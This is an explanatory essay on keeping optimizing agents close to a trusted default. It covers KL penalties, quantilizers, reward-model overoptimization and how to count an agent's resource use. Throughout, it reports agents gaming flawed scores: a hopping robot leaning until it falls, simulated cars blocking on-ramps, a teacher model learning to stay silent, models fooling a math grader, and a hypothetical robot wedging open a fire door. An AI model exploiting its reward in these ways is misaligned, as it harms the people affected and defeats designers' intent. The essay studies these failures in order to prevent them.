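Even an accurate electricity meter doesn't measure wear, noise, the force of the robot's feet on the floor, or the electricity a data center uses to train the policy. Saving energy sometimes reduces these costs anyway. Smoother control causes less wear on the motors, and BRUCE's lighter steps are probably quieter too.

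But minimizing energy can also produce unnatural movement. In early trials by Peri and colleagues without a reward for natural-looking movement, one robot learned to walk on two legs and drag the other two, which lowered its total torque. Another stood as tall as it could, because straighter legs need less torque to hold up the body, and had to take short, rapid steps to keep up its speed. Peri and colleagues considered some of these behaviors unsafe for a real robot. For their experiments on the Go2, they added a reward for moving like the manufacturer's own controller.

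Minimizing energy use can also make a robot more likely to trip. Lifting the feet high wastes energy on smooth ground, so training there favors shuffling. To prevent this, designers often add a reward for lifting the feet. Fu and colleagues instead trained their robot on uneven ground, where shuffling would make it stumble and lose reward.

Penalizing every such cost also creates problems. Shafiee and colleagues penalized contact forces above 180 newtons, and policies with a high weight on this penalty crossed far fewer gaps. Huang and colleagues added limits on self-collision, foot height and how fast the feet moved while touching the ground. BRUCE fell much sooner with all five constraints than with two, and none of the training methods they tried could meet the self-collision limit.

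## What does an agent do when departure from a default is the cost?

A designer can choose a way of acting that people already accept and have the agent depart from it as little as possible, instead of limiting each unmeasured cost separately. This default policy may follow many rules that nobody has written down, such as keeping clear of the emergency exits. Developers of language models routinely use this approach when they train a model to earn a reward and penalize it for writing differently from an earlier version of itself.

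### How far is one policy from another?

The hospital example listed each plan's KL divergence from the default in nats. If the agent does x with probability P(x) and the default does x with probability Q(x), the formula is

> KL = Σ P(x) × ln(P(x) / Q(x))

Suppose the default turns left at a junction half the time and the agent turns left 90% of the time. The agent's departure from the default, measured by KL divergence, is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or 0.37 nats. If the two exchanged policies, it would be 0.51 nats, so KL divergence isn't symmetric, as an ordinary distance is. It is infinite if the agent ever does something that the default never does.

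Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, interpret the quantity as how much evidence an observer watching the agent would gain, on average, that the agent and not the default is choosing the actions. This evidence accumulates, so ten such junctions give 3.7 nats.

### The smallest departure that meets the floor

Let p₀ be the default's success rate and s the agent's. The agent's total departure, measured over whole trajectories, splits into three parts:

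> KL = [s·ln(s/p₀) + (1 − s)·ln((1 − s)/(1 − p₀))] + s × KL among successes + (1 − s) × KL among failures

The bracket depends only on how often the agent succeeds. "KL among successes" measures how far the agent's mix of successful trajectories departs from the default's mix, and the last part does the same for failures. Neither can be negative, and both are zero if the agent keeps the default's proportions within each group. The bracket grows as s rises above p₀, so the agent raises s only to the success floor p.

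The best policy therefore multiplies the probability of every successful trajectory by p/p₀ and the probability of every failed one by (1 − p)/(1 − p₀). Its cost is

> p·ln(p/p₀) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀))

| Default's success rate | Successes multiplied by | Failures multiplied by | Departure needed for p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.10 | 0.49 nats |
| 0.1 | 9.5 | 0.056 | 1.99 nats |
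| 0.01 | 95 | 0.051 | 4.18 nats |
| 0.001 | 950 | 0.050 | 6.36 nats |

If the default already succeeds at least 95% of the time, the agent just follows it.

The same formula applies to revising beliefs. *Updating Probabilities* (2014) explains that someone who learns only that an event has probability α, and changes their other beliefs as little as possible, will use Jeffrey conditioning, which multiplies all probabilities inside the event by one factor and all those outside it by another. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proves the case where success must be certain. The agent then behaves as if it ran the default repeatedly until it succeeded, and kept only that success.

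A penalty weight leads to a policy of the same shape. Suppose a success earns a reward of 1 and the designer subtracts β times the KL divergence from the default. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows that the best policy multiplies each default probability by the exponential of the reward divided by β, then rescales the results to sum to 1. This multiplies the odds of success by e^(1/β). At β = 0.34, the odds rise 19-fold, which lifts a success rate of 50% to 95%.

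When time was the cost, the agent jumped from one route to the other as the penalty changed, and no weight produced a success rate of exactly 95%. With KL divergence, some weight produces each success rate above p₀ and below 1. But the designer has to know p₀ to find that weight, because the weight that raises a 50% success rate to 95% raises a 1% success rate only to 16%.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Mroueh (2025) finds the same two-factor shape in GRPO, a method used to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, so how strongly it pushes the model toward success changes as the model improves. Mroueh proves that, under mild assumptions, repeated rounds of training settle at a success rate above the default's.

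### Luck that the agent can't control

The derivation assumes that the agent can give any probability to any trajectory. A language model that writes text without using tools can do this in principle. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) note in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that each step only adds the model's chosen token to the text. A robot can't do this because its trajectory also depends on events it doesn't control, such as whether a lift jams.

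Suppose the default takes each of two corridors half the time. One corridor leads to success 96% of the time and the other 4%, so p₀ is 0.5. To succeed 95% of the time, the agent has to take the better corridor on 98.9% of trips, a departure of 0.63 nats instead of the 0.49 in the table. It also can't preserve the default's mix of successes, because that mix includes some successes in the worse corridor. No departure can raise the success rate above 96%. In a random environment, the formula gives only a lower bound on the departure.

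### Rare shortcuts become common

The least-departure policy raises the probability of all the default's successes by the same factor, including the harmful ones. Suppose a robot's default delivers a sample within a tight deadline on only 1% of trips, and in half of those deliveries it wedges open a fire door to get through. The default therefore wedges the door open on 0.5% of trips. An agent that must succeed 95% of the time makes every kind of success 95 times as likely, so it wedges the door open on 47.5% of trips.

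Leaving the door alone would increase the measured cost from 4.18 to 4.84 nats, because the agent would have to raise honest deliveries from 0.5% of trips to 95%. An agent that minimizes departure from the default has a reason to keep the harmful shortcut because the default includes it.

The increase depends on how capable the default is. If the default met the deadline half the time and still wedged the door on 0.5% of trips, the agent would wedge it on 0.95%. A harm that occurs only in failed attempts becomes rarer, because the agent fails less often than the default.

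Removing the KL penalty doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that a basic form of reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward converges, under certain conditions, to the successful policy closest to the starting policy. Because the model learns only from attempts it already makes, if half of its early successes come from a shortcut, training reinforces the shortcut along with the other successes.

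### Quantilizers

In 2015, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantilizer, an agent that puts an explicit limit on this amplification. It ranks the default's possible actions by expected score, keeps the best fraction q, and picks one of those at random. With q = 0.01 and a default based on human behavior, it picks from the best 1% of the things a person might do.

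A quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the default. For any cost that is never negative, its expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times the default's, even if nobody thought of that cost in advance. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work, gives the limits as 10 times the default's cost for q = 0.1 and 100 times for q = 0.01. Among strategies with this guarantee, the quantilizer achieves the highest expected score.

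When an attempt can only succeed or fail, a quantilizer can be identical to the least-departure agent. In the fire-door example, this happens when q is p₀/p, or about 0.0105. The best 1.05% of the default's trajectories contains all the successes, which are 1% of trajectories, and a few failures. The quantilizer chooses at random from these, so it succeeds on 95% of trips and wedges the door on 47.5% of trips. This is a 95-fold increase in harm, the most that the quantilizer's guarantee allows.

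The two approaches differ when scores vary by degree. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a KL divergence from the default of at most ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. If one action has an enormous score but only a one-in-a-million chance under the default, an agent limited only to the same KL divergence can raise that action's probability to about 38%. The quantilizer can't raise it above one in 10,000. The KL limit allows such a large change in the probability of a rare action because it restricts only the average departure.

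Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, examines what the guarantee requires. If the default causes an average loss of k that the score leaves out, the quantilizer's true performance is at least

> expected score − k/q

Suppose the unscored loss averages 1 point when the agent imitates people. With q = 0.1, that average could rise to 10 points, so quantilizing is guaranteed to beat imitation only if the best tenth of actions scores more than 9 points above the average.

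Carey shows that this reasoning fails when the unscored effects can also be large benefits. The default's great benefits and great harms might cancel out, giving an average loss of zero, yet the quantilizer could select the harmful actions and leave out the good ones. MIRI lists this problem among the proposal's weaknesses, and adds that a quantilizer depends strongly on the choice of default and behaves poorly when it makes repeated decisions.

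Carey tested quantilizers on three video-game-like tasks with flawed scores. One task scored a simulated hopping robot on how far it leaned forward, so an agent that maximized the score leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers outperformed maximizers on all three tasks. Compared with plain imitation of people, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better at hopping but somewhat worse on the other two tasks, including pinball, the only task where the guarantee applied. The trained quantilizers only approximate the ideal one, and they learned from a few hundred to a few thousand human attempts.

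### Actions, situations and effects

Measuring departure from a default requires choosing what to compare. The usual KL penalty in training compares the agent's actions with those the default would take in the same situation. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) shows how this can fail, using a simulated insulin controller for diabetic patients. The score gave too much weight to the price of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step took actions close to the default's, but the patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range.

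They propose comparing how often the agent and the default visit each situation. Patients rarely reach very high glucose under the default, so the agent is penalized for causing it even if every dose looked ordinary. They tried both comparisons in four simulations whose scores only approximated the true objective. In a traffic simulation, for example, the score was average speed, and cars trained to maximize it blocked the on-ramps to keep highway traffic moving freely.

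The table gives the true performance of the trained policies, where higher is better. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Watering tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | −57.4 | −29.6 | −599.0 | 2.4 |
| Default policy itself | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.9 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.3 |
| KL on situations and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.9 |
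| Chi-squared on situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.2 |

Every kind of penalty avoided the worst results. But in the pandemic and glucose simulations, the penalty on actions produced a policy no better than the default. A penalty that also compared situations allowed real improvement in all four simulations. Laidlaw and colleagues report each method at its best penalty weight, which they found by checking true performance. A designer who can't measure true performance would have to choose the weight some other way. Comparing situations is also harder in practice, because it needs a second neural network to estimate how often each policy reaches them.

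Chi-squared divergence is another measure of departure. It squares the probabilities, so large increases in rare behavior cost much more:

> χ² = Σ P(x)² / Q(x) − 1

Reaching a 95% success rate from a default of 1% costs about 8 times as much KL divergence as reaching it from 50%. In chi-squared terms it costs 110 times as much. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a guarantee for this measure that depends on r, the correlation between the score and the true objective under the default:

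> true improvement ≥ (1/r) × [improvement in score − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Both improvements are measured in standard deviations. With r = 0.8, a score improvement of 1 and a χ² of 1, the true improvement is at least 0.5. If χ² is 4, this lower bound falls to −0.25, so the policy might be worse than the default. Under this result, the pull toward the default should be stronger when the correlation is weaker. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on it.

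Changing the measure would not protect the fire door, however. With a pass-or-fail goal, the policy with the smallest chi-squared divergence also keeps the default's proportions among successes, so the robot still wedges the door on 47.5% of trips. Total variation distance is worse because it adds up how much probability the agent moves and ignores how rare an action was under the default. Moving 94% of trips from failure to wedging the door would give the same distance as moving them to honest deliveries. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a total variation limit, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximize the score, even if the default is perfectly trustworthy.

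A designer could also compare the world after the agent acts with the world if the agent had done nothing. This measure would count a porter's lost time or an open fire door, whatever the robot usually does. But inaction is a poor standard for an agent whose job is to prevent something. A diabetic patient whose controller does nothing becomes seriously ill, so the measure would penalize the controller for keeping the patient well, a problem that penalties for side effects have to address.

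### KL penalties in language model training

Most of the experimental evidence comes from training language models on human preferences. Developers ask people which of two answers they prefer, train a reward model to predict those choices, and then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model makes mistakes, and the KL penalty is supposed to keep the language model's output close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate.

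Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as the language model moves away from its starting point. Since human judgments are expensive, they used a large reward model to stand in for people and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. As training continued, the large model's score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the true score followed the curve

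> R = d × (a − b·ln d), where d = √KL

The constants a and b depend on the reward model. If a is 2.5 times b, for example, the true score peaks at about 20 nats and returns to its starting value at about 148 nats.

A KL penalty did not improve this curve. Models trained with different penalties had the same true score after departing by the same number of nats, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings. They also found that the improvement per nat depends on the method. Picking the best of 60,000 answers departs from the default by only about 10 nats, while reinforcement learning uses far more for a similar gain. A well-aimed change can transform behavior with little KL divergence, and a large departure can leave the score unchanged.

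*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same curve also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) fit a law that combines the KL budget with the amount of preference data used to train the reward model, and it explains 97% to 99% of the variation in their experiments. The safe number of nats therefore depends on how good the score is, and not on the language model alone.

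### Very large errors in the score

Kwa and colleagues ask whether a small enough KL divergence guarantees a good result. Their answer depends on how often the score is wrong by a very large amount. In a heavy-tailed distribution, such as the sizes of earthquakes or fortunes, extreme values are rare but not vanishingly rare.

Suppose that under the default, the score is too high by t or more with probability 1/t². Errors of 1,000 or more occur once in a million answers. A policy that produces them 1% of the time adds at least 10 points to its average score and departs from the default by only 0.08 nats. A policy that produces errors of a million once in 100,000 answers adds the same 10 points and departs by only 0.00015 nats. By choosing rarer and larger errors, the agent can get the same increase in score with an arbitrarily small departure, while its answers are no better than the default's.

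If errors are light-tailed, meaning extreme ones become rare very quickly, this strategy doesn't work. Kwa and colleagues prove that relaxing the KL penalty then makes the answers better without limit, provided quality has no upper limit and errors are independent of quality. They acknowledge that independence probably doesn't hold in practice.

Their tests on two reward models mostly suggested light tails. They searched for strings of text that one of the models would mistakenly score highly. A language model that used the best of these strings 1% of the time would have gained less than 0.03 points for 13 nats of departure. They conclude that the KL penalty can't be the only reason current training works.

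An agent with a pass-or-fail goal can't earn a million points from one rare success, so it avoids this problem. But the harm its score leaves out may still be heavy-tailed. If one success in 10,000 burns down the hospital, the least-departure policy multiplies the probability of that success by p/p₀, as it does for every other success.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Recent experiments help clarify the benefits of staying close to a default. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on math, science questions and tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can. Training on fixed example answers improved the new skill but damaged old ones. Reinforcement learning without an explicit KL penalty reached similar performance on the new task and left the old skills nearly intact.

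How far each model had moved explained the difference. In a small image-recognition task, KL divergence on the new task explained 96% of the variation in how much a network forgot, whichever method had trained it. In the language models it explained 71%. Shenfeld and colleagues then worked out which correct labels were closest to the network's existing behavior, and training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. The best predictor was KL divergence from the default to the trained network. The usual penalty measures it in the opposite direction, which predicted forgetting almost as well.

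Results on flawed scores are more mixed. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) describes the KL penalty as significantly reducing reward hacking, in which a model exploits errors in its score, but also restricting what the model can learn. Mroueh cites earlier work in which models hacked even simple checkable rewards when the penalty for departing from the default was weak.

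*GARDO* (2025), a study of image generators, identifies a case in which the KL penalty doesn't protect against a flawed score. If the default is equally likely to produce two images, the score alone determines which one the trained model is more likely to produce. With a penalty weight of 0.1, an image that mistakenly scores 0.2 higher than a better one becomes e², or about 7.4, times as likely.

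Other methods now outperform the KL penalty in some tests. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) steers training toward policies whose reward changes little when their parameters change slightly, because the reward model tends to be more accurate there. This beat a KL penalty across several tasks, including one where models had learned to fool a language model that graded their math. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measures departure by the direction in which training changes the model's parameters. Runs that ended in reward hacking changed direction much more than clean runs. Confining training to the directions seen in clean runs delayed the use of shortcuts.

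### Defaults learned by imitation

A designer rarely has a trusted policy in a form that a computer can compare with the agent's, so the default is usually a model trained to imitate people. Cohen and colleagues argue that this undermines the KL penalty. A good imitator gives a reasonable probability to whatever people do, but it may also give more than a negligible probability to things people never do.

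Suppose people never leave a patient's question unanswered, but the imitator gives silence a probability of 1% because it has too few examples to rule it out. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has a KL divergence of zero from the imitator, which is its default, but an infinite divergence from the people.

The problem is worst in new situations. When something happens for the first time, a careful imitator must assign some probability to people responding with a simple new rule, so an agent can adopt that rule with only a small KL divergence from the imitator. Cohen and colleagues prove that if an unprecedented event is easy to describe, some policy with a small KL divergence gets a nearly maximal score, however safely the people being imitated behaved. More training data reduces the problem extremely slowly, because simple unprecedented events keep occurring. The proof concerns an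 idealized imitator that no computer could run.

In their experiment, a language model played a teacher in a written conversation with a student, and its reward was higher when the student's replies sounded more positive. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5. The default was the language model before it was trained on this reward, and a hard limit kept the agent within 10 or 20 nats of that default over the whole conversation.

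With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The first silences were unlikely under the default and used much of the budget. Language models assign high probability to continuing a pattern, so once both sides were repeatedly silent, each further silence used very little of it. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing to fit more replies, and so more rewards, into the conversation. With 10 nats, it succeeded with the same strategy only some of the time. When another language model compared transcripts, it chose the untrained teacher over the 20-nat agent 89% of the time and over the 10-nat agent 85% of the time.

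A budget of ten nats lets an agent do consistently what the default would do about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a student with silence. Their experiment was small, with three trained agents at each budget after they discarded one that had learned poorly. It shows mild harm, but it supports the main step of the argument, that an agent can steer an imitator into simple behavior that people wouldn't show.

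They propose a more cautious default that keeps several plausible models of the people and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models gives it. If one of the models is right, the agent departs from this default at least as much as it departs from the people's actual behavior. The probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the agent asks a person for help with the remaining probability. Nobody yet knows how to compute such a default efficiently, and people would need to be available to answer the agent's requests.

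### When ordinary steps add up

A limit on how far each action departs from the default can still allow a harmful combination of actions. Suppose a robot turns left or right 20 times, its default is to choose each direction by coin toss, and another machine in the building unlocks the pharmacy if the robot makes one particular sequence of turns. The default would produce that sequence about once in a million trips. A robot that always produces it departs from the default by only 0.69 nats at each turn, and no single turn looks strange.

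Measured over the whole trip, the departure is 13.9 nats. But even a limit on the total has to be very strict. Under a limit of 10 nats, the robot could unlock the pharmacy on about 76% of trips, and under a limit of 1 nat, on about 9%. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 that chose among whole trips could unlock it on no more than one trip in 10,000.

A quantilizer that chooses each action separately loses that protection, because the limits on the individual actions multiply. With q = 0.1, six decisions can make a particular combination a million times as likely. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to sequences of decisions and gives an efficient way to compute the policy, but it assumes in effect that the cost of a sequence is the sum of separate costs at each step. The pharmacy command breaks that assumption, since no turn is harmful by itself.

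Cohen and colleagues found a similar effect in their conversations. They lengthened the conversations but kept the total budget the same, which lowered the average departure per token. The share of empty replies stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with a budget of 20. They advise developers to watch the total departure instead of the average per token.

### Who chooses the default?

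In language model training, the developer chooses the default, usually the model before reinforcement learning. For a robot, the default might be the manufacturer's controller or recordings of people at work. People affected by the agent benefit from this cost only to the extent that the default already accommodates them. If the recordings come from the day shift, driving noisily past hospital wards at night may add no cost.

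An agent can follow a harmful default at no cost. If the hospital's usual route wakes patients but succeeds 97% of the time, the agent meets a 95% floor without departing from it and will never look for a quieter route. If the default rarely succeeds, the agent has to make those successes more common, including any that came about for bad reasons. If the default never succeeds, every successful policy is infinitely far from it. Cohen and colleagues accept that staying close to human behavior may also prevent a system more capable than people from doing much of what it could do well.

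The designer can first try to remove known harms from the default. If the robot's default never wedges the fire door, the least-departure agent never does either. But the removal has to be thorough. Suppose it eliminates 99% of the cases in which the default wedged the door. About one in 100 of the remaining successes still uses the shortcut, so the agent wedges the door on 0.94% of trips, nearly twice as often as the original default did.

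Some methods also change the default during training. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* found that periodically replacing the default with the current model led training to regions where the reward was more accurate. Replacing the default also makes large changes look small, because each stage is measured only from the one before. Raising a success rate from 1% to 10%, then to 50%, then to 95%, with a new default at each stage, costs 0.14, 0.51 and 0.49 nats, or 1.15 nats in total. But the final policy is 4.18 nats from the original default, and the robot still wedges the fire door on 47.5% of trips.

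## What should be counted as the agent's resource use?

The hospital robot could deliver its sample with a recorded energy use of 2 kilojoules only because its meter did not record the porter's effort. The measurement boundary determines which uses of time, energy or other resources count as the agent's. A designer who tells an agent to use few resources must choose a boundary, and two defensible choices can give totals that differ more than tenfold.

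### Resources that the agent only holds

Suppose a program needs one computer for an hour but reserves 100 in case the job turns out to be hard. A busy machine draws 500 watts and an idle one draws 100 watts. The job uses 0.5 kilowatt-hours, the 99 idle machines use another 9.9, and nobody else can use any of the 100 machines for that hour. If the program switches the spare machines off, they use no electricity, but others still can't use them.

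A designer can count holdings toward resource use by multiplying the amount held by the time it is held. The program above would use 100 machine-hours. Holding 6,000 machines for a minute gives the same total, so a designer who worries about how much the agent controls at once also needs to cap the peak. This measure suits passwords and access rights less well, because several parties can hold them at once. An agent that collects passwords becomes able to do more without using anything up or depriving anyone else.

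### What the agent gives back

A robot that takes both lifts out of service all morning and then releases them has a gross use of two lifts for the morning but a net use of zero.

*Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives gross and net figures for Google's data centers. On average, the data centers consume 80% of the water they withdraw and return the rest. In 2024, generating their electricity emitted 345 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour on the local grids, or 94 grams after crediting Google's clean energy purchases.

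It is fair to subtract what an agent returns from what it uses if the return replaces what was lost. Water that goes back to the same river is available again. But buying clean energy doesn't necessarily reduce the fuel that power stations near a data center burn at a given hour.

### Work done by helpers

A language-model agent is often a small program that sends requests to a model running elsewhere. In *Energy per Successful Goal*, Panigrahy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) captured only 4.7% to 6.1% of the energy when they metered just the agent's own program, because the model ran as a separate program on a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that does most AI computation.

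Measuring only the GPU's energy isn't enough either. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the power used by a whole server while an agent worked on 50 coding tasks. The two GPUs drew 56% of the power and the CPUs 24%, with most of the rest going to fans and power conversion. When the agent ran tests or other commands, the GPUs were nearly idle while the CPUs kept working. *ProgRouter* (2026) gives groups of agents an energy budget but counts only GPU energy, treating CPUs, memory, storage and networking as negligible. That assumption looks doubtful given the server measurements, although *ProgRouter* includes only the energy added by the work, which for a CPU that is on anyway is less than its full power use.

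Every helper has helpers of its own, so the designer has to stop counting somewhere. One workable rule is to count whatever a helper would not have done unless the agent asked. That includes the porter's walk to the laboratory but not the porter's training.

### Training and equipment

That rule leaves out equipment that exists anyway, which can account for most of the cost. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a typical one-gigawatt AI data center costs $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Assuming, for illustration, that everything lasts five years, the up-front cost is $7.6 billion a year, more than eight times the operating cost.

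Dividing such costs among users lets an agent scored on average cost per task improve its score by taking on more tasks, whether or not anyone needs them. If training a model cost $100 million, each task's share is 10 cents over a billion tasks but only 1 cent over ten billion. Charging only running costs avoids this if the agent can't order equipment or train models itself. If it can, the designer should charge it the full cost of any equipment it orders and any models it trains.

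### When counting stops

Panigrahy and colleagues describe an agent that failed twice at a reasoning problem and finished on its third attempt. The attempts took 160, 167 and 159 joules, so counting only the last one would have recorded about a third of the energy. Averaging over the 21 model calls gives about 23 joules per call, which does not show that two attempts failed.

They count every attempt as energy used for the goal, but not the cleanup afterward. That is reasonable for comparing models. But an agent that minimized this total could leave its files and running programs for someone else to clear away, or take out a subscription that renews after the task ends. To include this resource use, the designer would have to keep counting until everything the agent started has ended or someone else has agreed to take it over.

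### Google's energy per prompt

Elsworth and colleagues measured the energy that Google's Gemini assistant used per text prompt in May 2025. They recorded the power supplied to the machines, added the energy used during idle time and for cooling, and divided the total by the number of prompts. They also calculated a narrower figure, similar to those in earlier benchmarks.

| Watt-hours per median prompt | Active chips only | Full measurement |
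|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Host processors and memory | Not counted | 0.06 |
| Idle machines | Not counted | 0.02 |
| Cooling and other overhead | Not counted | 0.02 |
| Total | 0.10 | 0.24 |

The full figure is 2.4 times the narrow one, partly because it counts more equipment and partly because the narrow figure covers only the most efficient tenth of data centers. The chips themselves use 0.10 watt-hours in the narrow column and 0.14 in the full one, so the choice of data centers accounts for a factor of 1.4. The added equipment accounts for the remaining factor of 1.7.

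Even the full figure excludes training, data storage, users' devices and the networks outside Google. Elsworth and colleagues leave out devices and outside networks because Google doesn't control them. Control is a natural boundary for a company looking for savings, but a poor one for an agent, because an agent can use resources it doesn't control, as the hospital robot does when it takes up the porter's time.

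The paper's figure of 0.26 milliliters of water per prompt includes cooling at the data center but not water used by power stations. Its figure of 0.03 grams of emissions per prompt is based on the net rate of 94 grams per kilowatt-hour. At the gross rate, the total would be about 0.09 grams.

Elsworth and colleagues rank Gemini's models by average energy per prompt, find the model that serves the median prompt, and report that model's average. They chose this median because a few prompts that have very long text or are served by underused machines distort the mean. But those prompts still use electricity, so multiplying the median by the number of prompts would not give Google's total.

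### Counting a whole run

An agent's task can involve dozens of model calls, so a per-prompt figure is a poor guide to the task's total resource use. In Luo and colleagues' tests, a coding task used about 2,989 kilojoules (0.83 kilowatt-hours), roughly 3,500 times Google's figure for a prompt. The comparison is loose because their server handled one request at a time, while Google's machines handle many at once and use less energy for each.

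Whole-run accounting also has to include failed attempts. Panigrahy and colleagues divide the energy of all attempts by the number of goals that pass a check, which they call energy per successful goal. In 6 of 14 comparisons, using this measure instead of energy per goal changed which model was selected. One model finished all 30 goals in a test but got every one wrong, so it had a value for energy per finished goal but not for energy per successful goal.

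*Repeating Work Can Lower Energy per Successful Goal in LLM Agents* (Panigrahy, Abkin and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment by the same group, who interrupted an agent with a tool error late in each of 30 tasks and compared ways of recovering.

| How the agent recovered | Correct runs | Joules per run | Joules per correct run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued after an error notice | 24 of 30 | 1,208 | 1,510 |
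| Continued, with the tools' current state in the notice | 26 of 30 | 1,337 | 1,543 |
| Repeated the interrupted part | 27 of 30 | 1,295 | 1,439 |
| Started over | 28 of 30 | 1,711 | 1,833 |

An agent that minimized energy per run with a success floor of 0.8 would continue after the error notice. With a floor of 0.9 it would repeat the interrupted part, and with a floor of 0.93 it would start over. Repeating the interrupted part uses the least energy per correct run, a measure that needs no floor. The success rates differ by only a few tasks, so the order could easily change with more data. The energy totals also exclude the steps between attempts, such as restoring the tools to an earlier state.

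Energy per success can't replace a success floor. Suppose one agent uses 10 joules per attempt and succeeds 10% of the time, while another uses 110 joules and succeeds 99% of the time. The first uses less energy per success, 100 joules compared with about 111, but someone who has only one chance to get the sample to the laboratory should choose the second.

### Tokens, operations and joules

Tokens are easy to count because providers bill by them. *AgentStop* (2026) notes that most tests of agents use tokens and delay as stand-ins for energy. Both are poor measures of energy use. Luo and colleagues' coding agent used 63 times as much energy per output token as the same server did when answering many simple requests at once. *Where Should Agents Live?* (2026) points out that each tool call adds text to the conversation, which the model must process in its next prompt. It cites measurements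 in which lengthening the conversation from 2,000 to 10,000 tokens roughly tripled a large model's energy per token.

Counting operations, the individual calculations a chip performs, would include the extra work of processing longer prompts but not the work of moving data. One entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The first figure also accounts for memory and communication between chips. There was a similar mismatch at a small scale in the recovery experiment, where reusing stored results cut the input tokens that needed fresh computation by 86% but cut the energy of recovery by only 8%.

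A measurement in joules includes the energy used to move data and, unlike a price, doesn't change with the market. But an agent's share of a server's energy depends on who else is using it. When Luo and colleagues raised the load from 1 request per second to 16, energy per token fell by a factor of 3.2. An agent could therefore do identical work on two days and have very different energy scores. A fixed model of the energy each operation takes would solve this problem, just as Zarov and colleagues solved it for elapsed time. A joule count also doesn't distinguish between sources of electricity.

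### What a dollar buys

Money can combine electricity, chips and wages in a single total, but prices change. Epoch AI, a research group, tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on tests of math, science and games. Roodman and Bye (2026) report in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that this cost has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a PhD-level science exam cost 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents, so the same budget would have paid for more than 700 times as many answers.

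The cost per task at a given level of performance can change a lot within a few months. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, reports that GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task. GPT-6 Astra was about two months old at the time.

If every plan becomes cheaper by the same factor, an agent that minimizes money subject to a success floor will keep the same plan. But a spending cap in dollars becomes looser. At Epoch's average rate, the designer would have to cut the cap by 47% every quarter to keep it equally tight. And if computation gets cheaper while staff time doesn't, the agent will have reason to compute more and ask people less. Suppose a robot can either ask a nurse which corridor is clear, at $1 of staff time, or run simulations that cost $2. It will ask the nurse. A year later, when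 the simulations cost 15 cents, it will run them instead.

The 13-fold rate is uncertain. Roodman and Bye found that prices fall about 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new and about 5-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates that the posted price per token, adjusted for quality, fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. Zhu's data did not establish any quality-adjusted fall in the price of a completed task, but they covered too few models to test Epoch's result. Large customers also get discounts on posted prices. A reader of Roodman and Bye's article objected that investors are covering AI companies' losses, in which case prices understate the resources used.

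Minimizing money and minimizing tokens can favor different models. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) reports that the newer model used 10% to 30% more output tokens than its predecessor but cost 31% less per task. The price of output had not changed, so the saving must have come from input, where OpenAI had increased its discount for rereading stored text. Lower prices don't guarantee lower spending. Panigrahy and colleagues cite Uber, where the price per token halved in a year but token use grew by 450%, and the company exhausted its annual AI budget within months.

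### People's time

Staff hours are the natural unit for work that an agent passes to people. Converting them to money at each person's wage gives the agent a reason to interrupt a porter instead of a surgeon, even if the porter is busier. It also counts unpaid time, such as a patient's wait, as zero. Counting hours directly gives everyone's time equal weight, but it treats eight one-minute interruptions the same as one eight-minute task.

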